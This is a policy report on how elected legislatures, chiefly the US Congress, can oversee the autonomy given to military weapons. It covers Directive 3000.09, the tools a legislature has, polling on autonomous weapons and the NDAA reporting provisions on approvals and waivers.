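# How Elected Legislatures Can Control the Autonomy Given to Military Systems

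## What is delegated to an autonomous weapon, and what a legislature can do about it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A few have existed for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as destroying radars or shooting down incoming missiles. Armed forces now want software to do much more of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets.

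Defence ministries write most of the rules on how much autonomy weapons may have. The best known is Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, approved the revision, and Congress did not vote on the directive. Yet elected legislatures vote the money for weapons, and in many countries they must consent to the use of force, so in principle they could set these rules themselves. But few voters follow the subject, and much of the information is secret or technical. How much a legislature can do in those conditions depends first on what a commander delegates to a machine.

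### One attack, step by step

A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that circles over an area before diving onto a target. Suppose a crew launches one towards a stretch of road where they expect enemy air-defence vehicles. The drone's sensors search the ground. When an object appears, either a person watching the video or the drone's software identifies it as a radar truck, or perhaps as a fuel lorry of about the same size. The next step is selection, the decision to attack this object. The last is engagement, when the drone dives and the warhead explodes. Until the last seconds, it may be possible to abort if a civilian car pulls alongside or the identification turns out to be wrong.

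A person can do each of these steps or leave it to the machine. Leaving the search to a sensor gives up little human control, since scanning a road harms nobody. Delegating identification is riskier because people tend to defer to computers, and an operator who sees a box labelled "radar truck" may accept the label. Militaries have long automated the final dive. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, operators largely piloted early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only at the end. Aborting an attack requires a radio link, so a crew cannot call the drone back once the enemy has jammed the signal, even if their orders require them to supervise it.

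Real operations mix these arrangements. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after losing the signal, rank targets by computer vision and detonate on its own. Even a crew that hands every step to the weapon has already chosen where and when to launch it and what kind of object it should attack. Much of the debate over autonomous weapons is about whether those choices give humans enough control.

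### The classes in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model does not. The system's software may find, track and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target, provided the operator decides what to attack. The Switchblade and "fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous under this definition.

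An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition. A newer example is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack under radio jamming without an operator.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". One example is the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could, but the crew can stop it from firing. Outside the Pentagon, people often call semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop", supervised ones "human on the loop" and other autonomous weapons "human out of the loop".

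These classes depend on how a force intends to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run an entire mission while an operator "on the loop" supervises. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, the operator still makes the final decision on each target, so users run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A new order or a software update could reverse that without anyone buying a new drone, which is a problem for a legislature whose main chance to object comes at the purchase.

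### Human judgment and the senior review

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The Defense Department directive's general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", which a 2018 US government paper called a flexible term. The paper argued that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A human decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon can meet the standard without hands-on control. Many states, campaigners and the European Parliament prefer a stricter standard, meaningful human control, which also lacks an agreed definition.

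The directive's procedural requirements are firmer. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for development and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. They must check, among other things, that the design allows human judgment, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment later change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers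 the weapon, the process starts again.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or software that is not itself a weapon, so its rules may not apply to a program that recommends targets to a headquarters, even if the program influences every strike that follows.

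The Department of Defense can also change these boundaries itself. The 2012 version of its directive exempted supervised weapons from the review when they defended crewed platforms and staffed installations. The 2023 version extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In 2026 the White House ordered the department to review and update the directive again within 90 days, but no replacement text was publicly known by early December. Human Rights Watch (2023), with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, urged the government to make the weapons reviews transparent, limit the waivers and put prohibitions into national law. The directive's reviewers and the working group that advises them all work for the executive branch. Congress is involved through separate laws that require the department to report to it.

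### Six tools

A statute is the most far-reaching tool a legislature has. It can forbid a class of weapon before anyone designs it, set conditions on development, or restrict use after fielding, and a defence minister cannot revise it by signing a new directive. It is also the hardest tool to use. In the United States, both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on measures that a Senate panel approved in 2026, which was only an early stage of this process.

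Funding is a legislature's classic means of control. Congress votes on it twice, once to authorise a programme, mostly through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and once to appropriate the money. Refusing the money can end a weapon in research, development or production, but it has less effect on weapons already in stock and very little on a cheap software change. Congress can also fund oversight, though the results may disappoint. In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office received $10.6 million to extend its oversight to programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. By February 2026 its oversight list covered just 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

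Legislatures that approve contracts act later and on one weapon at a time. In Germany, defence contracts above 25 million euros go to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Its members see the specific product and its price, and can stop the purchase before the weapon reaches a unit. By then, however, a company may have finished developing the weapon, and the documents the committee receives may focus on cost and delivery, with little about what the software may do on its own.

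A legislature can require reports on any stage, from a waiver of the review to a deployment abroad. Reports cannot stop anything by themselves, but members can act on them with the other tools. They also depend on the people who must write them. For example, Congress directed the testing office to report on how a reorganisation had affected its work, with a deadline 60 days after the 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so as of May 2026.

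Hearings and inquiries give legislators no veto either, but they take few resources and a single committee can start them. They can examine a weapon still being designed or a strike that went wrong years ago. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that scholars underrate them and that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave. That is plausible where the members asking the questions also vote on the budget. A committee without that power must rely on persuasion.

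Parliaments vote on the use of force after a weapon has been developed, bought and put into service. Refusing a mission keeps the weapon out of that conflict but does not change the stockpile, training or doctrine. A parliament may also approve a mission without mentioning weapons, which leaves the defence ministry to decide how much autonomy the troops' weapons will have.

### Overseeing an agent that knows more

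Political scientists describe the relation between a legislature and its military as a principal-agent problem. The legislature, as principal, gives a task to the military, its agent, because the military has skills and time that the legislature lacks. But the military also knows more about what it is doing and may want something different, such as faster fielding or fewer conditions. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps among scholars. One assumes that officials will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation amounts to abdication, while the other trusts oversight to prevent this. Autonomous weapons add another step of delegation, from the military to a machine whose behaviour its own officers may not fully predict.

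*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a much-cited article by McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), distinguishes two ways a principal can keep watch. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency actions on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine official decisions, raise complaints and seek remedies. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire-alarm oversight because it takes little of members' time and directs attention to matters that someone cares about. They also argued that a legislature that relies on it has not necessarily given up its duty.

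That argument assumes that someone near the harm can see it, knows which agency caused it and has a representative to call. A business with a grievance against a regulator meets all three conditions. The people under a drone strike are usually foreigners with no vote in the country that launched it, and even survivors can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The soldiers and contractors who could tell may face prosecution for disclosing it. A 2021 UN Security Council report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. Outsiders could not establish whether it had, even though its possible use had been reported.

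Some alarms go off despite secrecy. E-International Relations counts warrantless surveillance, the interrogation of prisoners at Guantanamo and the drone killings of suspected terrorists among those that went off in the United States. The Guantanamo prisoners were foreigners, so foreign victims are not always ignored. But the surveillance reached people on American soil, and the drone killings caused particular concern when the targets were American citizens.

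If alarms are unreliable, legislatures have to rely more on patrols, which legislators have little incentive to conduct. The political scientist Amy Zegart, writing about intelligence ten years after the attacks of September 2001, traced many of Congress's failures to its limited expertise and weak budgetary power over the agencies, and she attributed both to electoral incentives. Congress does still order some patrols. In 2024, a Senate committee report directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, to review the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI. GAO published the review, *Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2026.

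### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combined problem a "double black box" in her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*. National security decisions are already one black box, she argues, because the executive classifies them and courts mostly defer to it. AI systems are another because users and even programmers often cannot trace how a system reached its output. When an agency uses AI in national security decisions, outsiders cannot see the decision, and even insiders cannot fully explain it.

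In practice, legislators do not know what to ask. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Patel (2025) writes that members may not learn, for example, why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or what part the software played in civilian deaths. They may then not know which incidents deserve an investigation. They may also lack interest, since both American parties regard AI as essential to competition with China.

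*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Deeks explained her main remedy, a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on covert action law. The statute would require the president to approve such uses. Failing that, Congress should at least make the executive report on its use of AI, as it already must on offensive cyber operations and on sending troops into hostilities. Deeks would also create a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff, and bar AI from nuclear command and control. Lawyers inside the executive should help decide whether to use an algorithm before anyone builds it into an operation. Foreign allies and technology companies, which sometimes see what Congress does not, could add pressure. Most of these proposals are procedural because Deeks thinks legislators agree more easily on procedures than on what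 to forbid.

Patel supports reporting but doubts that the old models fit. A covert action is a discrete event that a president can report to Congress. Software that supports battlefield command may run around the clock, and somebody must decide which of its thousands of outputs to report. Members and their staff may lack the expertise to judge what they receive. She expects little from the companies, which push for military AI and warn against regulation. The objection about discrete events seems weaker for weapons than for command software, because approving a weapon, waiving its review and sending it abroad are decisions that each have a date and a responsible official.

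### The case for leaving it to the executive

Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that rules set in advance keep responsibility clear without a legislature's help. Under the directive, named officials approve the weapon, a commander orders its use within the approved limits, and trained operators employ it, all of them bound by the law of war. If it hits the wrong target, investigators know whose decisions to examine. A person has no time to approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, so rules set beforehand are the only human control available. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated targeting can also reduce the risk to civilians.

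This works best when the situation at impact resembles the one the commander approved. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. Under the directive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, and the commander's responsibility if the hunt goes wrong is also unclear. Keeping responsibility clear requires narrow limits on time, place and target, which a legislature could write as well as a ministry could.

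Another argument is that officials inside the executive hold the security clearances, see the test data and can object while a weapon is still being designed. Deeks herself relies on them, and they plainly have better access than any committee. It is less clear whether they have the staff and independence to use it. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports from a GAO audit that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports from the same audit that the department's AI weapons and projects do not always follow its own guidelines closely.

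The testing office fared worse. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and by that September the office had a staff of 45. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 within a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. It identifies a risk that flawed weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case. Still, the cut weakens the claim that internal checks can stand in for a legislature, because the secretary whose weapons the office tests was able to shrink it by order. Congress learned the details because a Senate committee had asked GAO, Congress's own auditor, to look into them.

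### Four tests

Nine cases show how legislatures have fared. Six concern autonomous or remotely operated weapons and police robots, and three are older or broader defence disputes included for comparison. The same questions apply to each.

One test is whether the legislature knew about the weapon or policy before the decision, in enough detail to tell what the machine would do and what a person would do. A report that arrives after fielding, or that names a drone without describing its software, only partly meets this test.

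The legislature needed real power to refuse, at a stage when a refusal would have changed the outcome. A committee that can only recommend does not meet this requirement, however good its inquiry.

One test of legislative control is whether the legislature addressed autonomy itself. Legislators often vote on a drone's price, its manufacturer or the war in which it will fly, and any of these votes can stop a weapon without settling whether a person or the weapon selects the targets. A legislature that knowingly permits more autonomy passes this test as well as one that forbids it, because in both cases the legislature made the decision.

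A ban that the next budget drops, or a condition that a ministry later interprets narrowly, achieves less than it appeared to when the legislature passed it. The newest cases, from 2026, are too recent to show whether those decisions will last.

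## What the public thinks of autonomous weapons, and how much it cares

The obvious reason for a legislature to take on a defence ministry is that voters want it to. In most polls since 2013, more people have opposed autonomous weapons than supported them, at least when the question didn't include a scenario. But people's opinion on an issue is separate from its salience, which is how much it matters to them. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that machines should never decide to kill, yet never raise the subject with a representative or change their vote because of it.

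### Majorities against, in most countries

Campaigners for a ban treaty often cite surveys by the polling company Ipsos. In late 2018, Ipsos questioned 18,795 adults in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that 61% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. A survey in January 2017 had found 56% opposed. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) covers another survey for the campaign, of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, in which 61% were opposed and 21% in favour.

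Ipsos used the same wording each time. It told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", and that these weapons were different from today's drones. It then asked respondents how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. This description is close to this report's definition of an autonomous weapon system, so the answers are more useful than answers to vaguer questions about "military AI". The mention of moral implications may have made some people more doubtful.

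Opposition in the 2020 round was strongest in Sweden, at 76%. In India 56% were in favour, although Ipsos warns that its Indian sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the population. When opponents were asked for their reasons, 66% agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 42% worried about technical failures. The same campaign commissioned a YouGov poll in ten European countries in October 2019. Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign, reports that almost three in four respondents wanted their country to work towards an international ban.

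Opposition looks weaker when people compare several military uses of AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six such uses, from reading satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least accepted use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People might well have rated a weapon designed for attack lower.

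Jungherr and colleagues also found that, for the fully autonomous system, a belief that AI benefits society predicted respondents' answers about four times as strongly as a moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions. Many respondents seem to have applied their opinion of AI in ordinary life to a weapon they had never considered.

### American polls during the Anthropic dispute

Several American polls date from February and March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 February the polling company Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% said a human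 should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 49% wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them.

Less than two weeks later, Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants limits on military AI. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment". But when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% said no and 29% said yes. The two questions are near opposites, so the drop in support for human control from 75% to 57% suggests some respondents were reacting to the phrasing.

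Two more polls that month were about the dispute itself. YouGov (2026) asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters whether they sided with Anthropic or with Defense Secretary Hegseth.

| View | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
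| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | ITIF | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The US should develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | ITIF | 21% | 16% | 35% |
| AI companies should be able to restrict military use | YouGov | 44% | 64% | 24% |
| Sides with Anthropic | Change Research | 47% | 78% | 14% |

The lower rows do not contradict the first, because a Republican can want a human to make the final decision and also think that a contractor should not tell the military what to do. But respondents who agreed on the principle split by party over who should set the limits, and the split was widest when the question named the two sides.

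### How far the opposition bends

In an early survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information about autonomous weapons and compared their answers (*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, 2016). Among respondents who got no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among groups who read that the weapons would protect American troops or be more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz said in a lecture that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

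In a 2025 Gallup poll, reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, almost the same split Horowitz found a decade earlier. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%.

Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans had found 55% opposed to autonomous weapons, thought Horowitz's experiment proved little. She argued on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that leading questions can get almost any answer, and that Horowitz had given people only reasons to like the weapons, with nothing about robots that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. In her survey, opponents tended to cite moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect their own forces.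 Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that her work had already established the baseline, so the useful test was whether opposition would survive good arguments for the weapons. He expected bad news about the weapons to increase opposition.

Horowitz's approach seems more useful for predicting what happens in a legislature, since ministers and manufacturers will certainly mention the troops and China. But their opponents will mention civilian deaths, and we can't tell from his experiment who would win that argument.

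The clearest results concern accuracy. In a June 2022 experiment reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose software does. Among participants told nothing about error rates, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

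Another group read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. This doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone (the share who chose it divided by the share who did not), which works out to a rise from 7% to roughly 13%. A third group read that the piloted drone carried a modestly higher risk. Their odds of choosing the autonomous drone were ten times those in the equal-risk group, or about 60% of the third group. A still larger safety advantage made no clear further difference, and a sizeable minority chose the piloted drone regardless.

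Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths had no measurable effect, although in a separate survey 57% thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone. Another sample of 300 people, given no risk figures, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%. So part of the opposition comes from a belief that autonomous drones make more mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos finding that most opponents object on moral grounds, though it is easier to choose a moral reason from a list than to stick to it when the alternative kills more civilians.

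The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran a related experiment, *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had a similar effect on people in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

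In the 2022 experiment, too, the machine was never worse than the pilot, and respondents got their error rates from the researchers. In a real debate, the figures would come largely from the defence ministry, which runs the tests and can classify the results. If majority opinion depends on how often a weapon hits the wrong people, the ministry is well placed to change it unless the legislature can check the figures.

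### Signs that few people follow the subject

None of these polls asked people to rank autonomous weapons against other issues. Broader surveys of foreign policy do ask about priorities, but they may not list autonomous weapons. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) asked 1,254 adults about Taiwan, NATO, drug trafficking and foreign aid, among other subjects. It found that 75% were worried that China might be better at AI, but it did not mention autonomous weapons. The omission reflects the pollsters' choice of questions more than the public's priorities, since respondents could not choose an item they were not offered.

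An open-ended question about the country's most important problem would be a fairer test of how much people care about autonomous weapons, because they answer it in their own words. But if the pollster grouped the answers under "defence" or "technology", the results would hide the few that mentioned autonomous weapons.

The ITIF poll comes closest to measuring this directly. Only 12% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and 56% had heard little or nothing. The poll covered one news story on one day, before the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and awareness may have grown afterwards.

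The same poll found that 54% were "very concerned" about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. It asked about six AI dangers, including misinformation and online tracking, and between 53% and 56% were very concerned about each. Because these figures are so close, they don't show which of the dangers people would act on.

Horowitz wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons were not a "hot button issue" for Americans and that poll answers might be non-attitudes, meaning opinions people form on the spot when asked. Later evidence fits that fairly well, since answers shift with the wording of the question and a fair number of people are unsure.

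The public's lack of interest is inferred from low awareness and unstable survey answers. That inference is reasonable for national politics in ordinary times, but people can quickly come to care about a local decision, as they did in San Francisco when the city's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill.

### What legislators do with a majority that is not watching

The best evidence on how low salience affects representation comes from domestic policy. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in the American states on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care, education and law enforcement, and compared it with state law. States were much more likely to have adopted policies with greater public support, but their laws matched majority opinion only about half the time.

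Policy can respond to public opinion and still fail to match what the majority wants. Suppose legislatures adopt a measure only once two-thirds of voters want it. States with more support will adopt it more often, but a state where 58% are in favour will not have it. Lax and Phillips found that salience was among the strongest influences on this gap between majority opinion and policy, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. When voters care about an issue, a legislator who defies them risks losing votes and can hardly claim ignorance of their views. When an issue gets little attention, party, lobbying and inertia have more influence.

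The finding can indicate a direction for defence but can't provide an estimate, because no comparable set of fifty governments decides the same question about weapons. Two differences suggest that policy matches public opinion less closely in defence. Parents can see what a state does to its schools, but hardly anyone can see how a loitering munition selects its targets. State legislatures also wrote many of the laws in the study, while Directive 3000.09 stays in force if Congress does nothing. Chu and Recchia (2022) and Lin-Greenberg (2021) did find political and military leaders responsive to public opinion about the use of force, but a decision to go to war is much more visible than what a drone's software is allowed to do.

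It is also hard to say what policy would match public opinion. The 79% who want a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force are, taken literally, asking for a ban on weapons that the directive permits. The Pentagon can answer that its standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", sounds much like what the 75% in the other poll asked for. Voters who do not follow the subject will not notice the difference, and a legislator who wants to leave the matter alone can truthfully tell them that a policy exists.

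Most people oppose autonomous weapons but care so little about the issue that legislators can probably get away with doing nothing. Nobody has shown that a member of any legislature lost a seat for failing to regulate these weapons. But members also have to guess what voters would think if an opponent raised the matter after a disastrous strike, and those voters would start from a strong preference for human decisions. Voting openly to let machines kill on their own, which few Americans support, is riskier than never voting at all. If members reason this way, public opinion constrains them a little, mostly by making them avoid the question.

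A more hopeful reading is that low public attention leaves room for experts in both parties to write sensible law. Because 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans want a human to make the final decision, members of either party could back a careful rule without offending their own voters. They could also include exceptions, such as for missile defence, that would be hard to explain in a campaign.

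Low public interest leaves legislators free to act on autonomous weapons but gives them little reason to. A member who spends months on the definition of human judgment will get little thanks for it, and the people who do care about the details, in the ministry and the companies, mostly want fewer conditions. Because few voters follow the issue, a legislature risks little by either neglecting it or quietly passing laws on it. Which it does probably depends on whether a few members have their own reasons to care, such as a committee seat or a military background.

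If the hopeful reading is right, the record should show limits on autonomy appearing in routine defence bills, with votes from both parties and little news coverage. The limits should also become harder to pass once a president or defence secretary has made them a question of loyalty.

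## US reporting laws: what Congress is told about autonomous weapons

Congress has addressed autonomous weapons in its defence authorisation acts for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each act has a provision requiring the secretary of defense to tell Congress something about how the Pentagon applies Directive 3000.09, but none of these provisions limits what a weapon may do. The information goes to the "congressional defense committees", meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. These committees also write the defence bill and its budget, so they could act on what they learn.

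| | Section 251 (fiscal 2024) | Section 1066 (fiscal 2025) | Section 1061 (fiscal 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change to the directive | None; the report is yearly | A waiver under the directive |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | 31 December, from 2025 | 30 days after the waiver |
| Content | The change and the reasons for it | Weapons approved, waived, under review or not approved | Reason, description of the weapon, expected duration |
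| Form | Briefing | Unclassified report, with an optional classified annex | Unclassified written notice, with an optional classified annex |
| End date | None | 31 December 2029 | None |

### Changes to the directive

In *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), the U.S. Congress asked for a briefing whenever the Pentagon modifies the directive. The section does not require a written document, public or not. Congress passed it eleven months after the directive's 2023 revision. At that time, DefenseScoop reported in *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023), the Pentagon had not confirmed whether any weapon had gone through the senior review.

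Section 251 requires a briefing only after the directive changes, which became a problem in 2026. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days. A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons deployed in or crossing their territory (Gallego 2026). He asked for answers by 26 June. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that he had heard nothing when he spoke to the news site NOTUS the week after he wrote, before the deadline had passed. Section 251 gave him no right to a reply, because the Pentagon had not yet changed anything. The 90 days ran out in early September, but by early December there was no public sign of a briefing.

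Section 251 also refers only to Directive 3000.09, whereas the two later laws add "or any successor". If the Pentagon cancelled the directive and issued a policy under another number, its lawyers could argue that it had not modified the directive, though the committees would probably object. The under secretary for policy also issues guidance on how to carry out the directive, and new guidance could change how reviewers understand "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring a briefing.

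### The yearly list

The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires reports on the weapons themselves. Each report must separately list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials approved for use, those that received a waiver, those under review and those that failed review. It must give dates only for approvals and waivers. The first report was to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary of Defense considered relevant, and each later report covers the time since the previous one.

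DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* highlighted the report's unclassified form as notable for public transparency. But the law does not require anyone to publish the report, and the Pentagon may put details in the annex.

Even a complete report could contain little detail. The Pentagon does not have to explain what a weapon's software does, what conditions the reviewers set or why they rejected a weapon. None of the four lists has to show where the military has deployed anything, although the section is titled "approval and deployment". The lists do not cover semi-autonomous weapons. At least in practice, they also omit supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, because those weapons skip the senior review from which the lists are drawn.

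The first report was due on 31 December 2025. No published copy is known, and there is no public confirmation that the committees received one. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them. The public therefore cannot tell how many approvals, if any, are on the list. Even an empty list would be useful to the committees, because they could ask whether the Pentagon had approved no such weapon or had treated every candidate as exempt. The second report is due at the end of December 2026.

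### Waivers

Section 1061 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about the deputy secretary's waivers of the senior review. Congress wrote this duty into the permanent US Code, so it does not expire in 2029. The same section extended the yearly lists to legal reviews. If the Pentagon waives a weapon's legal review, or the weapon fails it, the next report should now include that weapon.

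In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the notices a "small but critical step". Toh valued them for "a measure of transparency" but pointed out that they do not limit the waivers. That transparency is mostly for the committees. No notice has become public, and outsiders do not know whether the Pentagon has granted any waivers.

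Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but need not notify the committees again if the waiver lasts longer. If it extended a six-month waiver for three years, the committees would get a single notice at the start. The waiver might not appear again, because each yearly report covers only the period since the last. Basumallik and colleagues propose requiring a new notice for every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

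The committees are entitled to more information about a weapon whose review was waived than about one that passed. A waiver notice must describe the weapon and give a reason for the waiver, while an approved weapon may be listed with only a name and a date.

### A drone that changes class

Suppose the Army buys a loitering munition whose operator picks every target on a screen. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies it as semi-autonomous and exempts it from the senior review. Department guidance is supposed to require officials to document that exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. Neither the directive nor the three laws require the department to send that document to Congress. The committees may see the munition's price and quantity in a budget request without being told how its targets are selected.

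Two years later the manufacturer offers a software update for use when the enemy jams the video link. With the update, the operator marks an area of several square kilometres and chooses a type of vehicle, such as mobile rocket launchers. The drone then searches the area and dives on any vehicle it classifies as that type. A type of vehicle does not count as a "specific target group", so the drone now selects its own targets. The directive treats a drone modified in this way as an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review, but when Congress hears about it depends on what the Pentagon does next.

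If officials follow the directive, they might begin the review in February 2027, approve fielding in May and let units install the update in June. Because the review would begin and end between two yearly reports, the reports might never list the drone as "under review". The committees would find it among the approved weapons in the report due on 31 December 2027, about seven months after the approval, and units could have used it in combat by then.

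Congress would learn of the update sooner if the deputy secretary waived the review. If the waiver came on 1 March, the written notice would be due by 31 March, and its description ought to mention the new way of choosing targets. Units could still install the update and fire the drones before anyone in Congress read the notice.

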